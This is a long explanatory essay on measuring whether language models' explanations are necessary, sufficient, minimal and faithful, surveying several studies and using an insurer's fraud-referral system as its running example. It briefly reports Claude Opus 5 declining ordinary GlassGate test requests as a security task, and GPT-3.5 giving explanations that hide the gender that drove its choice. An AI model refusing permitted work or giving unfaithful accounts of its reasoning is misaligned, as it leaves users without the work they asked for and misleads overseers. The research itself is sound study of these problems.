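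The table shows the average rank correlation between the order in which a model listed its three features and the order of their measured scores. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The researchers count eight models, but four are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Advisor, PN | Advisor, PS | Risk, PN | Risk, PS |
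|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
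| Average | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |

If a model ranks three features correctly except for swapping two adjacent ones, the correlation is 0.5. Most of the average correlations in the advisor task are below 0.5. The rankings contain some information, but the order of the reasons in any single case is unreliable.

The models did better at naming features that matter in general. Across the 18 client features, the rank correlation between how often models cited a feature and its average PN was 0.903. A model could achieve this by naming goals, age and assets for nearly every client, without identifying what decided any particular case. In the risk task, the correlation was 0.690. Models cited attempts to get around safety rules most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the score.

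The models also left out important features. In the advisor task, at least one uncited feature had a higher PN than the weakest cited feature in 57.6% of responses, and a higher PS in 58.1%. The figures were 25.8% and 8.9% in the risk task, where a model that cited three risky passages that were present could leave out at most one.

This comparison is demanding in the advisor task because it sets the best of 15 uncited features against the worst of three cited ones. If all 18 features mattered equally and each run were a coin toss, the best uncited feature would score higher than the worst cited one about 98% of the time. The three cited features, however, had an average PN of 0.584, slightly higher than the 0.561 for the three best uncited features. The models therefore chose much better than at random, but they often missed individual features that mattered as much as those they cited.

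More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which features to cite. The share of advisor responses that omitted a feature with a higher PS fell from 76% without reasoning to 60%, 48% and 40% at low, medium and high effort. In the risk task, it fell from 25% to 12%, 9% and 3%. The order of the cited features did not improve as steadily. In the advisor task, its correlation with PN rose from 0.194 without reasoning to 0.452 at medium effort, then fell to 0.353 at high effort.

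The cited features also ranked differently by necessity than by sufficiency. The average correlation between the two rankings was between 0.18 and 0.35 in the advisor task, depending on the model, and between 0.38 and 0.87 in the risk task. An explanation that lists "the most important factors" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether "important" means necessary or sufficient.

### What to put in place of a removed fact

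A necessity score depends on what replaces the fact. If a tester changes the age of the burglary customer's policy from two weeks to three, the system will probably still recommend a referral, but it may not if the tester changes the age to ten years.

Pawar and colleagues measured this effect with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the risk task, replacing the passage for the top-ranked category with one from a contrasting category changed the score in 71% of runs. Replacing it with a different passage from the same category changed the score in 31%. The figures for the second- and third-ranked categories were almost the same, at 33% and 31%. If only the category mattered, swapping passages within a category should rarely change the score. A PN of about 0.3 in this task may therefore reflect a passage's wording or severity rather than its category. In the main experiment, deleting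 the passage for the third-ranked category changed the score in only 22% of runs.

Blanking out a fact can have a different effect from changing it. A claims system may treat an empty field as suspicious, so deleting the policy's start date makes it more likely to recommend a referral. Deleting words from ordinary text often leaves fragments that no one would write, and models can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. In the advisor task, substituting a contrasting value gave average PN scores of 0.615, 0.438 and 0.322 for the first, second and third cited features. Substituting "UNKNOWN" gave 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254. Both methods put the features in the same order, but contrasting values gave higher scores.

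The words around a reason also affect its sufficiency score. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested four small language models on words that people had marked as reasons for the correct label. In one movie review, those words were "the greatest family-oriented". A model gave the positive label a higher probability when given only those words than when given the whole sentence, because the other words made a negative label more likely. The score could also be zero because the discarded facts cancel out. If a police report lowers the probability of fraud as much as the customer's postcode raises it, deleting both leaves the probability unchanged.

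Kamp and colleagues found that models were usually more accurate on the texts with the highest scores, where the surrounding words contributed most, than on those with the lowest. They had expected models to do best on texts where the marked words were enough by themselves, and concluded that the score measures the influence of the context, not the strength of the reasons. But part of this pattern follows from the formula, because they calculated the score for the correct label. When a model misclassifies a text, m(x) is already low and the score cannot be very high. Kamp and colleagues also found that masking words gave similar scores to deleting them, so a neutral placeholder did not solve the problem.

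One way to avoid fragments is to write a realistic alternative. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to change one concept in a question and leave the rest alone. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. Its explanations often cited age, skills and character, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

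Their method compares how much each concept affects the answers with how often the explanations cite it. To measure the effect, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. Let p be the original probabilities of the two answers and p′ the probabilities after the change. The effect of swapping the genders is then:

Σ p′ × ln(p′ / p) = 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42

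For concepts with several possible values, Matton and colleagues average the effects of all the changes. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between a concept's effect and how often the explanations imply that it mattered. Gender lowers the score here because it has a large effect but the explanations never mention it.

Realistic edits have limits too, because the method assumes that a tester can change each concept independently. This works for gender in the nursing example, but not always for age, since a 26-year-old can't have 30 years of nursing experience. If the second model adjusts the experience to match the age, the test no longer shows which of the two mattered.

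### Supplying a fact that the model said was missing

A model's stated reason for rejecting an option is sometimes that the option lacks a particular fact. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such reasons by adding the missing fact. In one example, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from six options, and its stated reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added to that profile that the director died in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. When the added sentence was instead about a season of Chilean football, the model kept its original choice.

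Adding a missing fact to a profile comes closer to measuring Pearl's probability of sufficiency than the preservation rate does. The tester starts with a profile that lacks the fact and for which the model does not choose the option, then adds the fact and sees whether the model chooses it. If the model does not switch, the stated reason may still have mattered, because the option could have other faults that were each enough for a rejection.

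The first experiment used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and gave four options per question. In 25 of about 380 questions, the model chose the rejected option after Rastogi added the missing fact but not after the irrelevant sentence. The reverse happened in 7. This difference was statistically significant after correction for twelve comparisons. It was also significant, before correction, when Rastogi left out any one model. This is the study's most robust evidence that the stated reasons mattered. But the effect was small, since the missing fact produced only 18 more switches than the irrelevant sentence, or about 5% of the questions.

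A second experiment with three other models did not replicate the result. The counts were 10 and 6 out of about 310 questions, too few to tell whether the effect was absent or smaller. When the original models had six options per question, the counts were 32 and 15 out of about 550, and the difference was not significant after the correction.

The place where Rastogi inserted a sentence had a stronger effect. In 36 questions with six options, an irrelevant sentence moved the model's choice to the option the model had named as rejected, but the same sentence did not move it to an option the model had never mentioned. The reverse happened in 9 questions. The rejected option was often the runner-up, with an average probability of 14% before any edit, compared with 6% for the unmentioned option. A small increase in probability may therefore have been enough to make it the model's choice, but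 Rastogi's test of this had too few suitable questions to settle it.

Without the irrelevant sentences for comparison, a tester might have attributed every switch to the missing fact. Deletion tests need a similar control. A tester who deletes "no receipts" from the burglary file should also delete an unrelated sentence of similar length and compare the results. Rerunning the unedited file would show how often the recommendation changes by chance. Rastogi reran 1,264 unedited questions and found no changes.

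The added sentences also differed in other ways that complicate the result. The missing fact came from another option's profile in the same question, while nearly all the irrelevant sentences came from elsewhere, so the two kinds differed in how natural they seemed to the models. Among the third of questions where they were most alike in this respect, the odds ratio for the main effect was 2.00 rather than 3.57 and was no longer significant. Rastogi's original program also misread some answers, recording a rejected option as the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked. After Rastogi fixed this and two smaller faults, the number of significant comparisons fell from six to four out of twelve.

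Some of the models' reasons were also false. About 32% of the specific complaints were that a profile lacked something it contained. A tester can find these errors by checking the profile, without running the model again.

### Evidence that is enough but not needed

In the earlier example from *Lost in Interpretation*, switching from Hindi to English explanations made the cited passages more sufficient but less necessary. Switching to English had the same effect in all 24 of the study's comparisons, across two models, three tasks and four languages. When Qwen2.5-7B checked facts in Hindi, the share of answers that stayed the same with only the cited passages rose from 33.4% to 61.2%. The share that changed when the researchers masked those passages fell from 57.9% to 10.1%, while the model's accuracy hardly changed.

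The researchers interpret this pattern as a sign of after-the-fact justification, in which the model cites a neat summary of the evidence instead of what decided its answer. This may be right, but overdetermination would produce the same pattern. If two passages each support the answer and the model cites one, that passage will be enough to produce the answer but not needed for it, even if the model used both.

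One of their examples also shows that an argument may depend on evidence the model doesn't need to produce its answer. Translated into English, the premise is "It was raining, so she took an umbrella and left the house." The model had to decide whether this supports the statement that she used an umbrella because of the rain. It answered yes, and its English explanation cited only "It was raining". When the researchers masked those words, the model still answered yes, so they counted the evidence as unnecessary. But without those words, nothing in the premise mentions rain, so a reader would need them to accept the answer.

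In the film question, by contrast, the fact that the model named affected its choice but did not justify it. *The Hole in the Wall* was not one of the two films in the question, so learning when its director died was no reason to choose it. The added sentence was also not true of that film. Yet adding the sentence changed the model's answer.

### Asking models whether their own reasons are enough

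Another approach is to ask the model whether its reasons are enough. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2025) applies this to explanations of why a text is or is not toxic. The study tested three Llama models and Ministral-8B on 1,024 texts from each of five collections. Each model first gave its verdict, with reasons that were supposed to be sufficient together and not repeat one another. In a separate prompt, the model received the text and its reasons and had to say whether it needed more reasons.

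Llama-70B answered that its reasons were enough, without anything else from the text, in 89% to 98% of cases, depending on the collection. Llama-8B gave that answer in 46% to 62% of cases, but it added more reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral accepted its original reasons only three times in total.

The researchers then asked about individual reasons. They argue that any one violation, such as a slur, is enough to make a text toxic, just as either fact is enough in the burglary system with the "or" rule. A text is non-toxic only if it has no violations, so every reason is necessary, as in the burglary system with the "and" rule. When a model had called a text toxic, they showed it one reason at a time and asked whether it needed more reasons. When it had called a text non-toxic, they left out one reason at a time and asked the same question. The ranges in the table cover the five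 collections.

| Model | Said one reason was enough for "toxic" | Said it needed more after losing a reason for "non-toxic" | Gave an irrelevant reply about a single toxic reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 1–3% | 5–7% | 60–75% |
| Llama-8B | 73–81% | 12–28% | 0–1% |
| Llama-70B | 8–30% | 1–9% | 0% |
| Ministral-8B | 0% | 44–73% | 51–61% |

No model did well on both questions. Ministral's higher figures for non-toxic texts are misleading because its responses nearly always included a request for more reasons. Mothilal and colleagues conclude that the models often don't uphold their own reasons.

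This criticism is fair for the irrelevant and contradictory replies. It is less convincing for Llama-70B, which usually accepted its reasons together but not one at a time. The original instructions asked only for reasons that were enough together, so Llama-70B, like the second burglary system, could treat each reason as insufficient alone without contradicting itself. For example, several mildly insulting phrases might make a text toxic when one would not.

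The follow-up prompts also repeated the text and gave the verdict (toxic or non-toxic). If the list left out "there is no hate speech", the model could check this in the text, so it had some basis for answering that no further reason was needed. To test whether the reasons alone support the verdict, a tester would have to hide both the text and the verdict. These models are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

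Passing these tests shows only that a model applies its stated reasons consistently. A system that refers every customer from one postcode could pass all of them, as could the earlier program that refers Sunday claims. Whether the postcode is a good reason to suspect fraud depends on its likelihood ratio, which none of the tests measures.

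## Checking the output across all inputs that fit the explanation

Keeping one cited feature and blanking out the rest, as in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tests that feature on a single, nearly empty input. A stricter test lets everything else vary. A set of facts is a sufficient reason for an output if the system gives that output for every input that contains those facts. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any one fact would make it insufficient. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, call minimal sufficient reasons a prevalent form of explanation. In formal logic, they are sometimes called abductive explanations.

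### Insufficient, padded and minimal reasons

Suppose the insurer's system refers a claim if the customer filed early and has no receipts, or if the claim includes a forged document. One customer filed early, has no receipts, sent no forged documents and made another claim last year. The system refers the claim. The table compares three possible explanations for the referral.

| Stated reasons | Could the system pass another claim with these facts? | Result |
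|---|---|---|
| No receipts | Yes, if the customer filed late and sent no forged document | Insufficient |
| Filed early, no receipts, claimed last year | No | Sufficient but padded |
| Filed early, no receipts | No | Minimal |

An explanation that lists the whole file is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone is easy to achieve. Requiring the explanation to be minimal also rules out unnecessary details, such as last year's claim.

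The deletion algorithm finds a minimal reason by starting with every fact and trying to remove each one in turn:

| Fact to remove | Facts that remain | Does the system refer every claim with these? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed early | No receipts, no forged document, claimed last year | No | Keep it |
| No receipts | Filed early, no forged document, claimed last year | No | Keep it |
| No forged document | Filed early, no receipts, claimed last year | Yes | Drop it |
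| Claimed last year | Filed early, no receipts | Yes | Drop it |

One pass is enough, because adding facts to a sufficient reason never makes it insufficient. If the longer list failed without "filed early", any shorter list without it would fail too.

If the claim also included a forged document, either the forged document alone or the pair of early filing and missing receipts would be a minimal reason. The algorithm would return the forged document if it removed facts in the order of the table, and the pair if it removed the forged document first. The method is therefore useful when a conclusion is overdetermined. It also handles the earlier system that refers claims with at least two of three features. For a claim with all three, every pair is a minimal sufficient reason.

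A minimal sufficient reason can still be weak evidence. This system ignores police reports, so it refers early claims without receipts even when the police found signs of a break-in, and the minimal explanation leaves the report out. In the earlier example, a police report cut the probability of fraud from 17% to under 5%. An extra fact can therefore undo evidential sufficiency, though never output sufficiency in this strict sense.

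### Asking language models to find minimal reasons

*Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find minimal reasons for another program's decisions. The program, GlassGate, allows or blocks requests from AI agents, such as to send an email. It applies nine rules to ten features of each request. Only 124,416 different requests are possible, so a computer can try them all and list every minimal reason for any decision.

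In one case, GlassGate blocked an email that contained credentials and was addressed to a public web domain. The minimal reason was the combination of the email tool, the destination and the credentials. The request also came from an unauthenticated session with a destructive purpose and two earlier violations. Those facts made no difference to the decision, although they look like grounds for blocking the email. Blocked requests had 3.55 such misleading features on average.

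The models saw each request and decision but not the rules. They had 30 turns to submit altered requests or ask whether a proposed set of features was sufficient. On 120 requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an exact minimal reason 58% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 50% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 16%. Flash-Lite's answers were sufficient 94% of the time but contained about two features too many. A short instruction to remove unnecessary features raised Flash-Lite's rate of exact minimal reasons to 43% and Haiku's to 75%.

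Sonnet's score mostly reflects a formatting problem. In 55 cases it replied in prose when the test required a fixed format, and got no credit. When it submitted an answer, it was exact 92% of the time. Claude Opus 5 was exact on all 21 requests it answered, but those requests were easier than average, and it declined the rest because it treated them as a security task.

Arunkumar and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on worked examples. Some showed the deletion algorithm at work, and others showed Opus or Sonnet reaching an exact answer. They then tested the trained models on GlassGate and on three public access policies that were not in the training data. Every system in the table was instructed to remove unnecessary features.

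| System | GlassGate, exact | GlassGate, sufficient | Public policies, exact | Public policies, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0% | 25% | 8% | 85% |
| Trained on 148 Claude examples | 53% | 78% | 50% | 77% |
| Trained on 148 algorithm examples | 69% | 100% | 40% | 98% |
| Trained on 2,000 algorithm examples | 92% | 98% | 48% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

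Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that the small models learned a fixed routine for GlassGate, and that sufficiency carried over to new policies while minimality did not. But the untrained model already gave sufficient answers 85% of the time on the public policies, by citing nearly three features too many, so the trained models' 94% and 98% are only a modest improvement. The share of exact answers rose with training from 8% to at least 40%, which suggests that some ability to find minimal reasons did carry over.

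For GlassGate itself, training on the algorithm's examples worked better than training on Claude's. In two more rounds of training with 148 examples, the models trained on the algorithm's examples scored 88% and 97%, and those trained on Claude's scored 41% and 36%. It is unclear whether 2,000 examples are better than 148, because the only model trained on 2,000 scored lower than the best model trained on 148.

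They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Their first reward gave too much credit for sufficiency and for including relevant features, which led the model to pad its answers. The average number of extra features rose from 0.5 to 2.0, and the share of exact answers fell from 58% to 33%. The program that checked the answers made no mistakes, so the fault lay in what the reward measured. A corrected reward stopped the padding in one run, but exact answers on new requests rose only from 53% to 56%, which could easily be chance. In a second run with the same reward, they fell to 6%.

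These results depend on a tool that could determine with certainty whether a set of features was sufficient. Nobody can build such a tool for a language model that reads whole claim files, because there are far too many possible files to try them all.

### From every input to most inputs

Testers can instead draw a sample of inputs that share the cited facts and accept the explanation if the output stays the same for, say, 95% of them. Arunkumar and colleagues mention an early method of this kind, Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* reports that Ribeiro and colleagues found people predicted a model's decisions better after seeing several sufficient reasons than after seeing how much each feature added to the score.

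This relaxation weakens the deletion algorithm, because adding a true fact can now make a sufficient explanation insufficient. Suppose 100 claims have no receipts. Of these, 80 came early and include no forged document, and 20 came late, 15 of them with a forged document. The system refers 95 of the 100, so "no receipts" just passes. If the explanation adds "no forged document", only 85 claims fit it. The system refers 80 of those, or 94%, so the longer explanation fails. An algorithm that removes one fact at a time could therefore stop before it reaches a shorter explanation that passes.

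The result also depends on where the sample comes from. If forged documents are rare enough to ignore, the explanation "no receipts" could give very different results at two insurers that use the same system:

- At an insurer that opened last month, every claim is early, so the system refers all claims without receipts.
- At an insurer where 10% of claims without receipts are early, the system refers only 10% of them.

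Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) prove in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* that if a model's output can vary among the inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. For example, a tester who samples only the inputs that give the original output will find the explanation sufficient, but one who also samples the others may not. An explanation is sufficient under every distribution only if it passes the strict test, which requires the same output for every input that fits.

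*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves a related result for simplified copies of a model, which researchers build to explain the original's behavior. A copy can match the original on nearly all the data and still differ from it on rare cases. If those cases become more common, the copy makes more errors even though the original works as well as before. For example, a simple rule that reproduces nearly all of an insurer's decisions but fails on flood damage will be wrong much more often after a wet winter.

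Choosing values for the other features at random doesn't solve the problem, because it produces claims that could never occur, such as one from a customer who has held a policy for ten years and turned 18 last week. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a similar warning about removing features. Bassan and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier methods for finding sufficient reasons. They train neural networks to give a short sufficient reason with each prediction, and include a version of the test in which the other features can change only slightly.

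### SCSuff: letting the model supply the other inputs

It is easy to tell which inputs fit an explanation when it is a list of features, but harder when it is a paragraph of ordinary language. One approach is to find other inputs for which the system gave the same explanation and check whether it also gave the same output. DFKI, a German AI research center, attributes a test of this kind to Dasgupta and colleagues (2022). But a language model rarely writes the same paragraph about two different claims.

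Nguyen and colleagues' measure, SCSuff (short for self-consistent sufficiency), uses the model itself to generate the other inputs. The model first answers a question and explains its answer. A separate prompt then gives it the explanation and asks it to write other inputs that fit. The model answers the original question for each new input, and SCSuff compares the distribution of those answers with the distribution for the original input.

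Suppose a model gives a burglary claim a 90% probability of fraud and explains that the customer filed two weeks after the policy began and has no receipts. The model then writes new claims that fit this explanation, about a stolen bicycle, a missing ring and an emptied garage, each with a new policy and no receipts. If it gives all of them about 90%, the explanation is sufficient by this measure. If it gives 90% only to claims from one postcode, the explanation left out a factor that affects the model's output.

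The tester doesn't have to suspect the postcode in advance. In their slides, Nguyen and colleagues contrast this method with targeted tests, which look for one chosen influence. A tester might ask what 3! equals, suggest a wrong answer, and see whether the suggestion changes the model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Such a test can reveal only the effect of the suggestion. Where both kinds of test were possible, their results agreed.

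Nguyen and colleagues found that language models' explanations were generally insufficient. They regard the test as favorable to the models, since each model chose the inputs used to test its own explanation. A model's size, its accuracy and the uncertainty of its answers were only weakly correlated with its SCSuff scores. *Sufficiency is Relative*, an earlier version of the paper, called them uncorrelated. Either way, an insurer could not expect much better explanations just from switching to a larger or more accurate model.

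They also examined the models' hidden states, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. Those at the final token (the last word or word fragment) could predict which explanations would get the highest and lowest SCSuff scores. This might let developers flag poor explanations without generating new inputs each time. The result doesn't show that the models recognize their explanations as poor, because a hidden state can carry information that the model never uses.

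A low SCSuff score can mean that the explanation omitted something important, but it can also mean that the model wrote strange inputs. A high score can also mislead. If the model never includes a postcode in the claims it writes, the test will not reveal that postcodes affect its decisions. The model may also write only typical fraud cases and refer them all, although many real claims with the same facts would pass.

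### Explanations that give away the answer

The explanation "This claim is fraudulent because it shows signs of fraud" is an example of leakage, because it lets a reader recover the output perfectly but doesn't support it. A model that had to write other claims to fit this explanation would probably write suspicious ones and refer them, so the explanation could also get a high SCSuff score.

Researchers first met this problem in tests of simulatability, which measure how well an observer can predict a model's output with the help of its explanation. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used a small language model, T5-Base, as the observer. They counted an explanation as leaking if the observer could predict the output from the explanation alone, without the original question. They then calculated how much explanations improved the observer's accuracy, separately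 for leaking and non-leaking ones, and averaged the two results:

LAS = ½ × (gain with leaking explanations + gain with non-leaking explanations)

Suppose a model writes 100 explanations, 90 of which leak. For those 90, the observer gets 54 predictions right without the explanation and 81 with it, a gain of 30 percentage points. For the other 10, it gets 6 right without the explanation and 5 with it, a loss of 10 points. Overall accuracy rises by 26 points, from 60% to 86%, but the LAS score is only (30 − 10) / 2, or 10 points.

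Hase and colleagues did not treat leakage as a fault in itself, since a good reason often reveals the conclusion. They estimated that about 85% of human explanations leaked in one collection of commonsense questions, and about 97% in a collection about whether one sentence follows from another. Such high rates weaken the correction. When 97% of explanations leak, half the score comes from the remaining 3%, and when all of them leak, the score can't be calculated.

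*REV* (2022) tried to measure only the new information in an explanation. It starts from a sentence that merely combines the question and answer, such as "Chuck Norris could ride a horse", and measures how much the explanation improves a trained model's prediction of the answer beyond that sentence. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) object that this sentence already gives away the answer, so the explanation may have little left to add.

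RORA is designed to keep the scoring model from relying on words that leak the answer. First, a very simple model learns to predict answers from explanations alone, and the words it relies on most count as leaks. Jiang and colleagues chose a simple model because it should pick up shortcuts rather than reasoning. Another model then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. The scoring model trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that changes between them. The RORA score is the average log probability this model gives the correct answer when it has the explanation, minus the same average for a model without one.

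They tested four kinds of explanation on true-or-false questions. The scores are comparable only within a column.

| Explanation | No correction | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.121 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts and the answer | 0.673 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.505 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer only | 0.673 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

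Without a correction, an explanation that only states the answer scores 0.673. Raising the answer's probability from 50% to 100% would score 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so the scoring model assigned the answer a probability close to 100% after reading it. LAS scored an empty restatement above the relevant facts, and REV gave its highest score to the bare answer. Only RORA gave similar scores to the facts with and without the answer attached, and scored both well above the two empty explanations.

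People also rated explanations that four language models wrote for these questions, and RORA ranked the models in the same order as the people did. This is weak evidence for the correction, because the uncorrected score produced the same ranking.

RORA can also penalize good reasons, because the same word can both reveal the verdict and state the evidence for it. In a collection of fraud cases, "forged" would be one of the best clues to the verdict, so the simple model would probably mark it as a leak, even though "the receipt is forged" is a strong reason to suspect fraud.

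Another approach is to have the observer predict the model's answer to a slightly altered question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) does this and gives the observer the model's original answer with or without the explanation, so an explanation that only repeats the answer doesn't help. "The customer has no receipts" helps the observer predict what the model would answer if the customer found them, but "it shows signs of fraud" doesn't. The result still depends on which alterations the tester chooses. If none of them involves receipts, the useful explanation may do no better than the empty one.

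### How short a sufficient explanation can be

A long explanation takes more resources to produce and more time to check. In *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026) studied how much a model can shorten its explanations. The information bottleneck is a theory of compression. Applied to explanations, it favors those that keep only the information in the question that helps predict the answer.

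Seven language models explained their answers to 2,590 multiple-choice science questions, in English and in a Persian translation. They then rewrote each explanation under nine word limits, set 10% to 90% below the original length. A small model, Qwen3 1.7B, read each question with an explanation and gave probabilities for the four options. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak define sufficiency as the probability this small model gave to the correct option. The table shows the small model's scores with no explanation and with full-length explanations from four of the seven models.

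| Source of explanation | English accuracy | English sufficiency | Persian accuracy | Persian sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 80.7% | 47.9% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.7% | 87.3% | 80.2% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 86.2% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 90.0% | 86.2% | 75.0% | 71.6% |
| Command R | 85.0% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 66.1% |

The explanations greatly raised accuracy. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak report that the explanations also raised sufficiency for every model, but in Persian the sufficiency scores for Mistral and Command R are below the score with no explanation.

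The problem is probably in the baseline figures. When the small model picks a wrong option, the correct one can have a probability of at most 50%. Since 47.9% of the model's answers are right, its average probability for the correct option cannot exceed 73.9%. It could reach the reported 72.8% only by being almost certain whenever it was right and nearly undecided whenever it was wrong. That is very unlikely, so the baseline accuracy and sufficiency probably come from different calculations. The accuracy figures are a safer guide to how much the explanations helped.

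Shorter explanations generally scored lower, but the loss varied a lot between models. In English, accuracy stayed above 84% with explanations from DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini that were supposed to be 90% shorter. With Mistral and Llama 4 Scout, it fell below 75%, not far above the 71.2% reached without an explanation. Some models may have followed the word limits more closely than others, and a model that ran over its limit would appear to lose less accuracy from shortening. Some shortened explanations were noticeably less sufficient even though they scored as very similar to the originals on an automatic measure of meaning.

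Leakage may also be part of why short explanations succeed. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak masked option letters and exact copies of the options, but this doesn't catch paraphrases. In an example from Hase and colleagues, one option is "exhaustion" and the explanation says that people who run too hard are "likely to be exhausted". Masking exact copies would leave "exhausted" in place, and a very short explanation might contain little else.

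Brevity also conflicts with completeness. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) examined this conflict, and how measures of faithfulness account for it, in 75 models from 13 families. A model that mentions every fact in a burglary file will rarely omit one that mattered, but a claims handler will not learn which facts mattered. A test that penalizes only omissions therefore favors long explanations, as the first GlassGate reward did.

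The right length also depends on what the reader already knows. Qwen3 1.7B answered most of the English questions correctly without help, so a few words may have been enough to elicit facts it had learned in training. A claims handler who has never heard of sensor noise would need a longer explanation of why two photographs match.

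## Removing steps from a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought before answering, and its steps often build on one another. A tester can delete a step, corrupt it or cut the chain short, and have the model answer again. Suppose a model writes that a customer's policy began on March 1, that the burglary happened on March 15, that the loss therefore came two weeks into the policy, and that early losses are suspicious. It then recommends a referral. If the tester deletes the third step, the model can work it out again from the two dates, so an unchanged recommendation doesn't show that the step was useless.

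### Cutting chains short and inserting mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and the chains of reasoning averaged four sentences. In one test, they cut each chain off after every sentence and asked the model for an answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. If the answer rarely changes, the reasoning may be post hoc, meaning the conclusion was fixed before the model wrote the reasoning.

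The scores below are roughly the average share of cases in which the answer changed.

| Questions | Chain cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| Easy science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

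The model relied on its written reasoning most on algebra questions and hardly at all on easy science questions, which it could nearly always answer without the reasoning. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about one point.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the chains with rows of dots. This did not raise accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come merely from the extra computation that longer text allows. Rewording the chains hardly affected accuracy, which suggests that the wording did not contain hidden information that helped the model.

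Larger models often relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues suggest that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model. But a less capable model will usually make more mistakes, and its reliance on its reasoning doesn't make that reasoning more convincing.

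An unchanged answer in the mistake test is also ambiguous. The model may have ignored its reasoning altogether, or it may have compared the corrupted step with the question and disregarded the error.

### Separating the routes from prompt to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set out three properties that a faithful chain should have. Let P be the prompt, C the chain and A the answer:

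- **Sufficiency:** the chain determines the answer. H(A | C), the uncertainty that remains about A after reading C, is low.
- **Necessity:** the model uses the chain, so changing C changes A.
- **Completeness:** the chain captures everything in the prompt that mattered to the answer. I(P; A | C), the information that P adds about A once C is known, is close to zero.

A chain can have one property without the others. If the burglary model's recommendation depends partly on its written steps and partly on a postcode it never mentions, the chain is necessary but incomplete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) examines chains that an earlier test had classed as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint planted in the prompt. It replaces each chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. The results of the two tests can differ without either being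 wrong, because the hint test measures completeness and the dots test measures necessity.

To measure the routes separately, Jia and colleagues use attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words. They either block the answer's attention to the prompt, which leaves the route through the chain, or block its attention to the chain, which leaves the direct route. They then use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the model's normal answer probabilities with those under each block:

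direct effect = KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

necessity = KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

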